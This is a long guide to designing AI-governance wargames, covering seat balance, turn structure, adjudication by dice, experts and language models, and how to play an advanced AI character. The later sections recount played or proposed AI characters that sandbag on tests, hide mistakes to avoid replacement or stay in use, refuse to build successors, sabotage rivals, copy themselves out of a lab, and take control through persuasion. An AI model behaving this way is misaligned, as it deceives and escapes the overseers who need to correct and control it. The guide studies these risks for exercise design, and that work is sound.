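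The merger also leaves the two people from the rival lab without a company. If it happens in the second turn, they could spend three turns watching, wasting an hour and a half of an executive's time. The facilitator should offer them new roles with some independent power. For instance, the rival's chief executive could take charge of the 25 safety units, and the merged lab could need that player's signature to release a new model. Washington will probably have to promise something like this anyway to get the rival lab to cooperate.

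### Powers that don't need computing power

The civil society coalition has no units, so it needs other sources of influence, such as lawsuits. If it challenges the merger in court in the second turn, the ruling will usually come in the fourth. Until then, the labs have to decide whether to combine their research teams, knowing that a judge may order the teams separated again. A lawsuit filed in the fourth turn won't produce a ruling before the exercise ends, so the coalition can only use it as a threat. The player should know this from the start.

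Publication works faster, because the coalition can publish the engineer's documents about the leading lab's hidden mistakes as soon as it has them. That would give the US government grounds for demanding outside tests, and the rival lab a reason to resist handing over its models. But the coalition can publish them only once. It may get more by showing them privately to the president, who would then have to choose between acting on them and hoping they don't leak.

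The coalition cannot call a strike without the trade union federation, which will want something in return, most likely a promise to put jobs ahead of safety rules in the next negotiation. The coalition could lose some of its own members by making that promise. Dividing the powers this way gives both seats a decision to make, whereas a coalition that could call strikes itself would not need to talk to the union.

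These powers affect the government through public approval. In the example exercise, 48% of Americans approve of the US government at the start. If approval falls below 40%, Congress insists on voting on any emergency measure, including a forced merger, which delays the measure by one turn. As a guide, the facilitator subtracts about five points for a damaging publication and five for a large strike. Either one alone would leave approval at about 43%, so the government could still act without a vote, but both together would lower it to about 38% and cause the delay.

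The coalition can't stop the merger alone, because that would be unrealistic, but with the union's help it can delay the merger by three months, which is long enough for Beijing to make a counteroffer. The person playing the press and public matters too, because the government loses five points over a story only if that player prints it.

A fixed threshold is crude, since real presidents sometimes push through very unpopular measures, but players can plan around it. They should all learn the number in the briefing, or the vote in Congress will look like something the facilitator made up to rescue the weaker side.

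### Measuring balance in a playtest

In a playtest, the organisers can measure balance as the share of turns in which a seat's moves changed another seat's options. After each turn, the note-taker checks whether each seat's moves gave another seat a new option, removed one, or made one much more expensive or much slower. The American ban on chip exports in the Paris game that TIME described would count because it took away China's supply, but a speech that everyone ignores would not. A deal counts for both sides if it changes what a third seat can do.

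A first playtest of the example exercise might produce these invented results:

| Seat | Turns in which its moves changed another seat's options | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US government | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| Chinese government | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Leading US lab | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Civil society coalition | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Press and public | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Rival US lab | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| AI character | 2 of 5 | 40% |

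The scores don't need to be equal. A reasonable minimum is for each seat to have an effect in 60% of its turns and never go two turns in a row without one. Here, the order of the turns is more useful than the percentages for finding the cause of a low score. If the rival lab had an effect only in its first two turns, the merger caused the problem, and its players needed a better position afterwards. If the AI character had an effect only in its last two turns, the designer may have intended that, because the AI grows more capable during the story. Its player still needs something to do in the first hour.

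With only five turns, one doubtful judgement changes a score by 20 percentage points. Two people should mark the turns separately and compare their answers. Three playtests, which give 15 turns, are much better than one. A shy player can also cause a low score. The simplest way to check is to put someone else in the seat for the next playtest. If the new player also scores low, the seat's powers probably need changing.

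A high score can also hide a problem. A government that starts a nuclear war in the second turn scores high because it destroys everyone's options. So after every turn, the note-taker should also ask each player whether they seriously considered a different move. If the Chinese players keep answering no, the scenario has probably left them too few realistic choices, even if they are greatly affecting everyone else.

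When a seat scores too low, it is usually better to give it something that another player needs than to give it more computing power, which makes it resemble the labs. The seat could offer a signature, a piece of evidence or access to a market. The other players will then come to it, which also helps someone who is too shy to interrupt a conversation between players in more powerful roles.

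## Running turns and deciding what happens

How useful a seat's powers are depends partly on how the facilitator runs the turns. A player whose signature everyone needs must have time to bargain over it, and a lawsuit is only a threat if the facilitator might let it succeed. Most contests follow roughly the same cycle of hearing the news, talking, writing down moves and learning the results.

Contrary Research runs this cycle very fast. A shared screen shows the state of the world for 30 seconds. The five teams then talk openly for two minutes, negotiate privately for two minutes, and have two more to submit their moves. Six rounds take under 40 minutes, not counting the time the AI game master needs to work out the results. That pace may suit a company retreat, but it would be too fast for officials who have never met, because they would spend the first private phase introducing themselves.

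The example exercise has 30 minutes for each turn:

| Minutes | Phase |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | World update |
| 2–6 | Open discussion |
| 6–14 | Private negotiation |
| 14–16 | Final writing of moves |
| 16–28 | Adjudication |
| 28–30 | Public and private results |

In the second turn, the update might be that a senator has called for an inquiry into the leading lab's hidden mistake. During the open discussion, the American president says she is considering a merger of the two American labs, and the Chinese leader warns her against it. In private, the rival lab's chief executive urges the civil society coalition to sue. Players then fill in a form for each move, stating what they are doing, what they want to achieve and why it should work. They have only two minutes for this, so they should start writing while they negotiate.

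At the end, the facilitator announces the public results and hands out the private ones on paper. Everyone learns that the president has ordered the merger. Only the Chinese players learn that their attempt to copy the leading lab's model has failed, and only the lab learns that somebody tried.

### Secret moves and trust

Moves can be secret in two ways. In the example exercise, nobody sees anyone else's moves until all the seats have submitted theirs, and each seat may also keep one of its moves hidden after the results.

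The first kind of secrecy matters most for agreements. Suppose two labs have agreed to pause for one turn. For each lab, the outcome is worth 4 if both pause, 3 if it races while the other pauses, 1 if both race, and 0 if it pauses while the other races. If they move one after the other, the second lab sees the first one pause and pauses too, because 4 is better than 3. The first lab can predict this, so it can pause safely and the agreement holds.

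If the labs move at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. Let *q* be the probability that the other lab pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Pausing is better only when *q* is above one half. Two labs that both prefer a mutual pause can therefore still race because neither trusts the other enough. Taking turns hides this problem and makes a treaty look easier than it is. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, a lab would race whatever it expected the other to do, and the agreement would need penalties as well as trust.

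This also gives players a reason to negotiate inspections. If the labs have agreed on inspectors, the facilitator can show each lab how the other plans to use its computing power before the moves become final, while players who didn't ask for inspectors have to guess each other's plans.

A move that could stay secret after the results are announced needs two rulings, one on whether it works and one on whether anyone notices. A government could steal a model and be caught, or fail without anyone finding out. Using a single ruling tends to leave out both outcomes, because success is then treated as staying secret and failure as being discovered.

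Simultaneous moves can also conflict. If Washington bans chip exports in the same turn that a Chinese company buys chips, the facilitator needs a rule for which comes first. A simple rule is that faster actions take effect first, so a ban in force today stops a shipment that takes six weeks.

### Shortening the turns

A turn should cover a short enough period that players can respond before events overtake them. The US Army War College's Pacific Strategy exercise, about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, shortens its turns as the crisis gets worse. According to War Room (2026), the college's online journal, the first day covers six months of preparation for war. The second day has two turns of a month each, and the third has two turns that together cover 72 hours of fighting. NSI's Arctic wargame, in which an AI played Russia, used short turns throughout, with five turns covering roughly 24 hours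 of crisis.

AI exercises have a similar problem when AI starts to speed up its own development. In the version run by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, a turn always takes about 30 minutes to play but can represent one to three months, so the facilitator can slow down imagined time when more is happening. Contrary's rounds always represent about six months, but by late 2027 in its background story, AI systems make a year's progress every week. At that rate, teams would have two minutes to respond to 26 years of progress in a single round.

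The example exercise keeps its three-month turns because, in the main variant, the length of projects that AI can finish grows by only just over 50% per turn. A designer who wants AI progress to speed up dramatically in the last hour of play should switch to turns of a month or a week for that hour.

If turn length changes during the exercise, delays have to be set in months rather than turns. The civil society coalition's lawsuit takes two three-month turns. If turns shrink to one month, the ruling takes six turns and will probably come after the exercise has ended. Courts and parliaments can realistically fall behind like this, but the players who depend on them should hear about it at the briefing.

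### Six ways to decide what happens

Many moves need no ruling. If a lab decides to hold a press conference and nobody tries to stop it, it happens. The facilitator only has to rule on *contested* moves, which are those that another player opposes or that could plausibly fail.

The hardest of these in an AI exercise are about things nobody has measured. Suppose the player with the AI character wants to copy the AI to rented servers without its lab noticing. One facilitator may think this nearly certain to work and another may think it absurd, and neither can look up the answer. Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in wargaming, calls the adjudicator the game's dominant player, because the adjudicator controls the reality that everyone else sees. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, applies his argument to AI judges. It is just as relevant to people, and each method of adjudication brings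 in a different person's assumptions about AI:

| Method | Speed | Consistency | Transparency | Whose assumptions about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator's judgement | fast | low without notes | low unless the facilitator gives reasons | the facilitator's |
| Argued claims | slow | low, since arguments differ | high, as everyone hears them | the most persuasive players' |
| Dice | seconds, once someone sets the odds | odds may vary, and luck always does | high if players hear the odds first | whoever set the odds |
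| Fixed rules | fast for moves they cover | high | high if players can read them | the designer's |
| Expert panel | slow | better than one person, probably | good if members show their estimates | the experts' |
| Language model | usually under a minute | depends on its instructions | written reasons, which may not be the real ones | the developer's, the training data's and the prompt writer's |

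In the early, free-form version of Intelligence Rising, CSER had an expert use their own judgement to narrate the results of every action, including secret ones. This method handles strange moves well and needs no preparation beyond finding the expert. The designers later wrote rules for resolving actions and generating random events, but rules can only cover moves the designer thought of. The Prussian army's wargames of the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires had gone back to judgement because the tables were too slow.

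With argued claims, as in a matrix game, players argue over whether a move would work and the facilitator decides. Future of Security's *Wargaming for Security Analysis* recommends this method for adding pressure from opponents without building a separate game system. For the AI that wants to copy itself, the leading lab's head of safety could point out that the lab monitors all outgoing data, and the AI's player could answer that the AI wrote the monitoring software. Everyone learns from this exchange, even if the facilitator rules badly. However, it takes several minutes and reveals the move to the whole room, so it doesn't work for secret moves.

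An expert panel can rule on a move that needs to stay secret. Tom Mouat, who runs the British military's wargaming school, has each participant estimate the odds independently, then has everyone reveal their numbers at once. Groups of fewer than about twenty use the median, so that one extreme opinion has little effect. If three experts give the AI's escape a 30%, 40% and 80% chance, the ruling is 40%, while the average would have been 50%. The person who said 80% may know something the others don't, so it is worth asking them why before the roll if there is time.

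### Dice and the size of a move

Dice can't replace the other methods, because somebody still has to set the odds. But they keep the facilitator from deciding the result directly, and rolling them also shows players that a good plan can fail. Mouat (2025), in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, warns that some people associate dice with childish games or gambling, or don't understand the probabilities. With ministers or executives, the facilitator can use a random number on a screen instead. Mouat also notes that chance can distract from leaders' decisions, and many good games don't use it.

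Odds should be given as numbers because words are too vague. Mouat finds no adjective that most people understand as a 30% chance, so if a player says a move will "definitely" work, he would ask for the percentage.

With two six-sided dice, 15 of the 36 combinations add up to 8 or more, so a move that needs an 8 succeeds 42% of the time. If the facilitator gives a +1 bonus for a good argument, the player needs only a 7, and the chance rises to 58%. The same bonus raises the chance of a move that needs an 11 only from 8% to 17%. On a 20-sided die, +1 normally adds five percentage points regardless of the target, which makes it easier for a facilitator to judge the effect of a bonus.

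Bonuses can also add up unnoticed. In the exercise that Epstein analysed, players stated their own odds, and the rules added a point on a 20-sided die for each argument in favour and subtracted one for each against, up to a limit of three. The players' stated odds averaged about 59%, but under the rules their moves had an average 74% chance of success. Counting arguments encourages players to write long lists of weak ones. It is safer to give one bonus for the best argument and one penalty for the best objection.

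The facilitator also has to decide how much a single roll covers. Suppose the Chinese government wants to steal the leading lab's model. It has to recruit an employee, get a password, reach the right server, copy the files and get them out of the building. The facilitator could give the whole plan one roll with a 60% chance of success. If each of the five steps instead gets its own roll at 60%, the plan succeeds only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). For the whole plan to have a 60% chance, each step would need about 90%.

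A facilitator who doubts a plan can therefore accidentally make it fail by asking for more detail and rolling for each answer. This most disadvantages players who explain their plans carefully. The steps also aren't really independent, since an employee who can get a password can probably reach the server too. The example exercise uses one roll for each move's stated aim. The facilitator splits a move only when the players could change course halfway, for example by cancelling the theft after the employee refuses.

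A roll can also show how well or badly a move went. Mouat distinguishes several kinds of success and failure, including an "unfortunate success" and a disaster. If the merger of the two labs needs an 8 and the dice show exactly 8, the merger could go through but a third of the rival's researchers could resign. A result like that gives more players something to respond to than a plain yes or no.

### Language models as adjudicators

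Contrary's AI game master reads all the teams' moves at once, decides how they interact and describes the result. A person would struggle to do that for up to 15 moves in a few minutes. Contrary tells its players that there are no dice and no luck, and that results depend on strategy, negotiation and how well they anticipate the others.

Letting a language model decide outcomes without dice doesn't remove luck, because the model can give different answers to the same question. Epstein, who runs a consultancy that designs exercises, tested how much this matters. He took 378 scripted moves from nine games about a real incident in July 2026, in which AI agents taking an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He kept each move's original die roll and changed the adjudicator. In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The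 move succeeded under the rules, but it failed when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, free to set its own target, chose 12.

Epstein then ran Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 again on the same moves. The second run changed 14% to 16% of the outcomes when the models set the targets themselves, and 3% to 6% when they started from the rulebook's target and could only adjust it. The example exercise has about 30 contested moves over its five turns, as calculated below. At these rates, a second run would change four or five outcomes if the models set the targets, but only one or two if they started from the rulebook's.

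Such changes are easy to miss if the designer checks only how often moves succeed. A panel of four models changed the outcome of 40 of the 378 moves compared with the rules, but total successes rose by only eight, so the two methods would look equivalent even though different players won. In more than 1,500 rulings, the models never used the option of saying they were unsure, so the facilitator can't rely on a model to flag a difficult case.

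The test measured stability, not accuracy. No human referees ruled on the same moves, and a model that sticks to a bad rulebook will be consistently wrong. Still, starting from written odds takes a designer very little work, and it also lets players read the odds and object to them.

ExpertTheory's online platform, Providence, also uses AI to adjudicate games that people play against each other. Its first game with an AI adjudicator was about a zombie outbreak. Each team received a private packet every turn, and all teams shared a news feed. A newsletter writer who had played many Providence games came second. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* reproduces the writer's moves for the United States and the news that followed.

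The news closely reflected what the player had written. In one move, the player made a $3 trillion stimulus conditional on American states accepting federal authority, and had the president mock an influencer on a podcast. The next feed had separate stories about trouble for the stimulus and a chaotic broadcast in which the influencer hit back. It also reported that a group of Southeast Asian countries, which no player controlled, had accepted the player's offer of a joint taskforce. The feed grew from seven headlines to fourteen after one turn. A human facilitator could hardly write that much between turns, and such a detailed response gives every team a reason to think its moves mattered.

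Negotiation went less smoothly. Russia and the United States spent two turns arguing about whether Russian scientists could leave a shared laboratory in Alaska, and the EU asked for American military help but didn't decide in time what to offer in return. Fast AI adjudication doesn't speed up negotiation between players. The same player later won a game about Syrian minerals that had four turns instead of the platform's usual three. In Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from getting my first win*, the player calls the extra turn the best part because it allowed more depth and time to prepare a decisive last move.

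Anyone who copies the Providence format should add reasons to the headlines. From "Stimulus faces turbulence", the American team can learn that something went wrong, but not whether it would have done better with a smaller package or without the podcast. The team's move also combined several actions, so the adjudicator had to decide what counted as one move, just as a facilitator using dice would.

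The Army War College gave its language model less authority. The teaching staff discussed the main results themselves and decided the outcome of large battles, while the model drafted timelines, estimated losses and recommended outcomes. In the first trial, nobody gave it criteria for these recommendations. It based them on how each plan balanced risk against decisiveness and used allies, and how well it combined different kinds of forces. War Room notes that these criteria resembled the college's own teaching. The staff had given the model the course material, which probably explains the resemblance and shows how an adjudicator can take on its organisers' views without anyone deciding that it should. The model sometimes invented facts, so a person had to check every report.

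When AI models play some of the seats, an adjudicating model may favour text that resembles its own. Epstein cites 2024 research that found this bias in language models that grade answers. To reduce it, the organisers can use an adjudicating model from a different company than the models playing the seats. They should also submit a few deliberately hopeless moves in rehearsal to see whether the adjudicator approves them.

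Automation may not reduce the number of staff a game needs. At Global 21, a US Naval War College game with more than 700 participants, detailed computer simulations helped decide the results. In *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report that the simulations meant the game needed more people and expertise, and that heavy computation fitted badly with a game played in separate turns. Writers from the same college had argued in War on the Rocks that more technology doesn't necessarily make a game more rigorous.

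### Eighteen moves in half an hour

In the example exercise, the seven seats with human players submit two moves each per turn. The four AI-run seats submit one each, to limit the facilitator's work, which brings the total to 18. If a third of the moves are contested and each of those takes two minutes to adjudicate, adjudication takes 12 of the turn's 30 minutes. If half are contested, it takes 18 minutes and the turn overruns by six. Five such turns would overrun by half an hour, and the timetable has only ten spare minutes.

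These numbers help explain why the player who had tried both The Endgame and the AI Futures exercise disliked the hasty, improvised rulings. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* reports that in The Endgame, China could launch a cyberattack on the United States simply by declaring one, and the two countries were at war early in the game. Some Prussian officers made a similar complaint when umpires stopped using their tables, saying there was "no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly".

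Before the exercise, the designer can list the 20 moves that players are most likely to make and write down odds for each, using only five levels, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. When a player makes a move, the facilitator finds the closest one on the list and adjusts its odds by at most one level. A language model can also suggest odds from the same list, which the facilitator can accept or change. In the Army War College's exercise, questions such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours kept coming up. War Room recommends agreeing on such facts beforehand, partly so that competitive students can't claim a ruling is unfair. The equivalent facts for an AI exercise are how long it takes to train a new model, build a data centre or replace a stolen password.

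The note-taker should record each ruling and the assumption behind it. *AGI Animals wargame* reports that several teams in the Warsaw exercise on animal welfare tried to use AI tools in fields they weren't built for, such as using a tool for developing meat substitutes to choose campaign targets. A facilitator who allows this is assuming that AI tools can work outside their intended field, and should rule the same way for the next team.

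Contested moves also don't all need two minutes. The assistant can sort them while the players are still writing, and group those that affect each other, such as the merger and the lawsuit against it. Small moves get a quick roll. In Warsaw, one donor tried to assassinate the American president, and a ruling on a move that big changes every other seat's next turn. If the facilitator needs longer to decide, they can announce that nobody yet knows whether the president has survived. The War College's staff similarly gave themselves more time by announcing the main results at once and the details 30 to 60 minutes later.

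Twelve minutes of adjudication per turn would also leave the players idle for a total of an hour. They can use that time to keep negotiating, as long as they don't change their submitted moves, and the person playing the press can interview them for the next bulletin. For one or two public moves each turn, the facilitator can rule in front of everyone, announcing the odds and allowing one short objection before the roll. Experienced wargamers often say that players accept a defeat if they understand why they lost. Epstein couldn't trace this to a published source and hasn't tested it, but giving a reason takes only a sentence: "The court refuses to stop the merger, because the coalition had no evidence that it would make the labs less safe."

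## Playing the advanced AI systems inside the story

A facilitator can easily explain why a court refused to stop a merger, but it is harder to explain why a plan failed when the planner is an AI cleverer than everyone in the room. Designers can avoid this problem by not having the AI make plans. Some exercises treat AI as a technology that the other players develop, and others treat it as an event that the facilitator introduces. If the AI is a character with its own goals and moves, someone has to decide what it would do.

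### A technology, an event or a character

Intelligence Rising treats AI as a technology rather than a character, and everyone loses if a team develops it carelessly. Players learn that haste is dangerous, and nobody has to guess what a hostile AI would do. But the AI can't hide its abilities from its developers or offer the Chinese government a deal. People who regard AI as a tool will be comfortable with this, but those who expect AI systems to have their own goals will object that the rules leave out deception.

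RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario presents AI as an event in the story, with nobody playing the AI agents. The agents attack people, so players have to take AI agency seriously. The format suits a short session with ministers because it needs no extra player. However, a sceptic can object that the organisers simply decreed a rogue AI, and someone who fears rogue AI can object that a real one would have adapted.

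A designer who makes the AI a character assumes that it has fairly stable goals, plans over months and can act without instructions. People who think AI systems mostly do what their users ask will dispute this, and may suspect the AI's player of adding human ambition or resentment. The role sheet should say plainly that the player represents the AI itself, since The Endgame left this unclear. The game designer who wrote about The Endgame would assign the role of criminals with stolen models to the players who represent the public.

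Playing an AI as a character adds behaviour that nobody would have scripted. In one run of the AI Futures exercise, the AIs were misaligned but refused to build more capable successors because they doubted that they could control them. In another, the US government took over the leading lab, and the American AI stopped helping with research until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. In a third, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. Its player said afterwards that this was meant to ensure a smooth transition.

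It is unclear how realistic the refusals are. An AI that won't build its successor faces the same problem as a lab that pauses, since another company's AI may go ahead anyway. Training also favours AIs that believe whatever keeps them productive, such as that their successors will be easy to control. But a more capable AI might see the danger more clearly than people do and be better at coordinating with other AIs. The stories help find possibilities but provide little evidence of how likely each one is.

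### How the AI Futures exercise plays it

Before the game starts, the person playing the AI rolls dice to determine what the AI values, as Adler did. The possible results include aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. In a 2024 run, the dice gave the AIs something close to true morality. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who played OpenAI in that run, reports in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* that it ended well only because of this roll. The players agreed on a pause, but it was too loose to work.

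The AI becomes more capable every round, at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. As it gets better at training more powerful AIs, the labs increasingly rely on it to build its successors. The order in which it gains abilities also matters. Mowshowitz found that how the game went depended a lot on when AI became better than any human at persuasion.

Other players ask the AI for advice, at first because it is useful and later because going without it would put them at a disadvantage. In Mowshowitz's run, the AIs could gain control just by seeming helpful and aligned, without manipulating anyone, because each player expected to lose to rivals who delegated more. Afterwards, Mowshowitz thought the pressure to trust the AIs, and to accept disaster if they turned out to be misaligned, was even stronger than he had realised.

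Only the AI's player knows the AI's goals for certain. The labs can test it, but a misaligned AI can conceal its aims by doing good work and waiting. Waiting is hard for a person who has given up an afternoon to play. War on the Rocks notes that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that is absent in real life. A player with only five turns may attempt an escape in the third, even though the best plan would be to look helpful for two years. The example exercise reduces this pressure slightly by requiring every player to say in the debrief what they would do next, so the AI's player can reveal a plan that has barely begun.

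China starts the AI Futures exercise with a stolen copy of the AI, so from the first round there are two copies with the same training but different owners. If one person plays both, the copies can cooperate perfectly without exchanging a message, which gives the AI side a large advantage that the designer may not have intended. *Two AI risk related game design ideas*, which sketches a role-playing game about an AI takeover, has a better solution. When copies of the AI can't communicate, the facilitator takes some of the AI's players into another room, and each group plays its own copy.

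### The AI that won by persuasion

In the "Optimal China" run, where China was the cautious government, the AI sought power but had some ethical limits. These kept it from the flagrant misconduct that the American labs were testing for, so the labs missed the danger. A player who wrote about the run thought that real labs also lack good tests for power-seeking and persuasion, because it is hard to build an artificial situation that would bring out either.

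Much of the AIs' strength came from giving advice. Once AI is capable enough, everyone with any power needs an AI adviser. In the game, the AIs used every conflict among the humans to advance their own goals. The same player concluded that an AI that is very good at persuasion, but not yet superhuman at it, can use it to effectively take over. Even an AI that obeys all its rules can become dangerous this way. If its advice slowly changes what a lab's leaders believe, they may rewrite those rules to match its values.

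One of the AI's goals was to follow its written rules, so the group used OpenAI's published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The AI's player put principles such as human rights ahead of obeying the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. When a power struggle broke out inside an American lab, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. A designer can prepare for this by stating on the lab's role sheet who may change the AI's instructions. In the example exercise, the chief executive of the leading lab writes them and the head of safety can read them.

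People disagree about whether real AIs will be this persuasive, and the player had doubts too. At the conference where he played the exercise, Mowshowitz met people who thought the best human persuaders were already close to the limit. He found that absurd, because an AI could start by imitating those persuaders, then read every signal in a conversation, take unlimited time to think and rehearse its arguments on simulated listeners.

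A tabletop exercise can't show how persuasive an advanced AI would be, because a person supplies the AI's arguments and the facilitator decides whether anyone outside the room believes them. It does provide some evidence about the people in the room. If the player in the president's seat follows the AI's advice, an ordinary person has persuaded them, though they may have agreed more readily because nothing real was at stake. To learn more from these exchanges, the facilitator can have players persuade each other only by talking, and use dice only to decide whether crowds, parliaments and others without a player are persuaded.

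### A few AIs or millions

A reader of the "Optimal China" account objected that the game had far too few AIs. The reader expected an AI's goals to come mostly from its instructions, with the developer's rules only setting limits. Copies of the same model with different instructions would then have different goals, and the world would contain thousands or millions of separate, equally intelligent AIs. One to four AI factions would represent such a world poorly.

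An organiser replied that these AIs would have very unequal amounts of computing power. In the game, the copies in OpenAI's data centres had essentially the same instructions and worked together. They made up 20% of the world's AIs at the start and a little over 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The rest could cause trouble or warn people but had little power. The group did try to represent them. In one phase, the public had access to the best models, and the public's AIs made little difference, though they might have mattered more during a pause.

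Computing power is a good measure of a faction's strength only if the AIs using it share a goal. The leading lab in the example exercise has 35 of the world's 100 units. If it uses 25 of them to serve customers who write their own instructions, the lab's own faction has only 10 units, and the customers' AIs could have many different goals. But if training has given the model a hidden desire for power, the AIs running on all 35 units may share it, whatever the customers ask for. A few factions are therefore a fair approximation in an exercise about hidden misalignment, but a worse one in an exercise about misuse, where the danger comes from what thousands of different people tell their AIs to do.

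A close race between labs is a better reason to add a second AI character. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a world in which two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind the leader. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leader discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. With rivals one month behind, a lab that did this could lose its lead almost immediately, and the rivals' AIs might be misaligned too. If a different player controls each AI, the AIs could bargain with or betray each other.

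The example exercise has twelve people, so there is room for only one AI character, which represents the leading lab's models. The exercise treats the rival lab's and the Chinese company's AIs as technologies rather than characters. If China steals the leading lab's model, the facilitator plays the copy and gives it the same values as the original.

### Standing in for a superintelligence

Like Adler, Mowshowitz took part as a player and saw a problem with giving this role to a person. He thought the AIs seemed to be the hardest role in the exercise, and one of his readers called it a missed opportunity that no AI had played them.

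Some groups deal with the gap by assuming that the AI would have found a way to win. In a run in Washington that included former officials, the AI openly went rogue, and the players unplugged every AI server in the world. Locking everything down properly took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to fight it. At the end, they largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably beat them by hacking, manipulation or something they could never think of. They may have been right, but nobody played out the AI's victory, so the run can't convince anyone who doubts that a single hidden AI could win.

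Other methods make the AI's player more effective during the game. *Two AI risk related game design ideas* represents faster thinking by letting the AI's players pause the game whenever they like, so they can discuss a plan at length or do a year's research in an instant. That works when everyone at the table plays the AI, but in a contest the other players would have to wait. Instead, the facilitator can give the AI's player the scenario a few days before the session and discuss possible plans with them.

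Better judgement is harder to represent. The same post gives the AI "undo" tokens, each of which cancels something the players have just done, as if the AI had foreseen that it would go wrong. If a plan has a 50% chance of success, one token raises that to 75% and two raise it to about 88%. One token only raises a 10% chance to 19%, so the player still needs good ideas. Undoing a public move would disrupt everyone's turn, so the facilitator can roll for the AI's move privately before the deadline and let the player replace it if it fails.

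The facilitator can also give the AI's player hints, such as the odds that a move will succeed or a fact from another seat's private role sheet. Each hint should have a source in the story. The AI could plausibly know about a secret merger plan if it drafts the president's letters, but probably not if Washington has never used it. Players can then protect themselves by limiting what they let the AI see, a decision that any government using AI also faces.

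Favourable odds are the simplest method and the easiest to overdo. If the AI has to copy itself out of the lab, earn money and avoid discovery in three separate moves, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan works about 13% of the time. Moving each roll up one level on the example exercise's list of odds, to 70%, raises this to 34%, and a second level, to 90%, raises it to 73%. A facilitator who adds two levels because the AI is "very smart" has largely decided the ending. It is better to set the bonus before play and tell the players about it in the debrief.

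Several people can also play the AI together. Kokotajlo's 2023 post *The Treacherous Turn is finished* announced a role-playing game in which all the players act as one misaligned AI and the facilitator controls the humans who oppose it. Each player typically runs one of the AI's specialisations, so one person can plan a hack while another works on persuasion. A comment on the Berkeley megagame suggested having an online audience play the AI, since it could process far more information than the people in the room. A closed session with officials can't broadcast its moves, but observers in the building could help.

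*Two AI risk related game design ideas* suggests bringing in someone more skilled than the other players. In its proposed version of the video game *StarCraft*, a player can build a supercomputer that summons someone from a higher skill level. The newcomer may secretly be disloyal, though this is less likely if the player has built alignment research centres. The player can threaten to destroy the supercomputer, but has to hand over troops to get any help, and a clever newcomer might use them to escape. Policy exercises have no skill rankings, but the designer can give the AI role to the strongest player, ideally someone who has played before and knows the technology well.

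None of these methods produces a plan that no human could have thought of. They make human plans faster, better informed or more likely to work. The players defeating the AI is therefore only weak evidence that people could defeat a real superintelligence. It is more worrying if the AI wins without bonuses, because a real one could presumably do at least as well, provided the facilitator's rulings were realistic.

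The AI in the example exercise doesn't reach superintelligence in the main variant, so modest advantages are enough. Its player keeps each advantage once it arrives:

| Turn | Longest software project at the start | New advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 week | can advise any seat that asks |
| 2 | 1.6 weeks | learns one private fact about a seat it has advised |
| 3 | 2.4 weeks | can ask for the odds of any move before the deadline |
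| 4 | 3.8 weeks | can replace one failed move per turn |
| 5 | 5.9 weeks | gets odds one level better when hacking |

The game designer who wrote about The Endgame suggested that the AI's players might begin mostly as spectators and gain powers as the models improve. If the AI can give advice from the first turn, its powers can still grow, but an official or executive playing it won't sit idle for an hour. The table of those powers should stay private, because players who know which turn the AI becomes dangerous can plan to shut it down the turn before.

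### Drawing the AI's values or fixing them

If the AI's values are drawn at random, the organisers may never see the situation they care about. Suppose each draw has a one-in-three chance of producing a misaligned AI. The chance that three runs all go by without one is (2/3)³, or about 30%, and it takes eight runs to bring that chance below 5%. An organiser who has promised a ministry a lesson about losing control of AI shouldn't rely on a single random draw.

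Fixing the AI's values guarantees the lesson but can make the players' doubts pointless. Suppose the AI's values are instead drawn at random, with a one-in-three chance of misalignment, and the lab has a test that catches 60% of misaligned AIs and wrongly raises an alarm about 20% of aligned ones. An alarm raises the probability of misalignment from 33% to 60%, while a clean result lowers it to 20%, so the lab's players have a difficult decision either way. If they have heard from colleagues that the AI is always hostile, they learn nothing from the test and will try to shut the AI down at once. The chance that the AI is aligned also makes caution risky, because the players could be switching off a system that would have helped them.

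For research, drawn values add another source of variation to a method that already has many. War on the Rocks points out that wargames are normally run only a few times and with uncontrolled variables, which would be unacceptable in other sciences. A researcher who wants to know whether a new treaty led one group to pause while another raced should at least give both groups the same AI.

Organisers planning three runs can use three cards and deal one to each group without replacement. Exactly one group then gets the misaligned AI, and no group knows whether it is the one. The cards for the example exercise also have to fit the opening briefing, in which the AI has hidden a mistake from its testers:

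| Card | What the AI wants | Why it hid the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-follower | to obey the lab's written rules | its training rewarded high test scores |
| Guardian | a good future for humanity, whoever runs the lab | it feared that the lab would replace it with a less careful system |
| Power-seeker | more influence, without directly harming anyone | it wanted to stay in use |

Only the power-seeker counts as misaligned here, though a president may also see the guardian as misaligned if it refuses a request. For a single run, the AI's player draws a card in private and shows it to the facilitator, who needs to know the AI's values to rule on the labs' tests. If the client wants an exercise about misalignment, the organisers choose the power-seeker instead of leaving it to the draw, and still truthfully tell the players that the AI's values are secret.

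## Having language models play some of the seats

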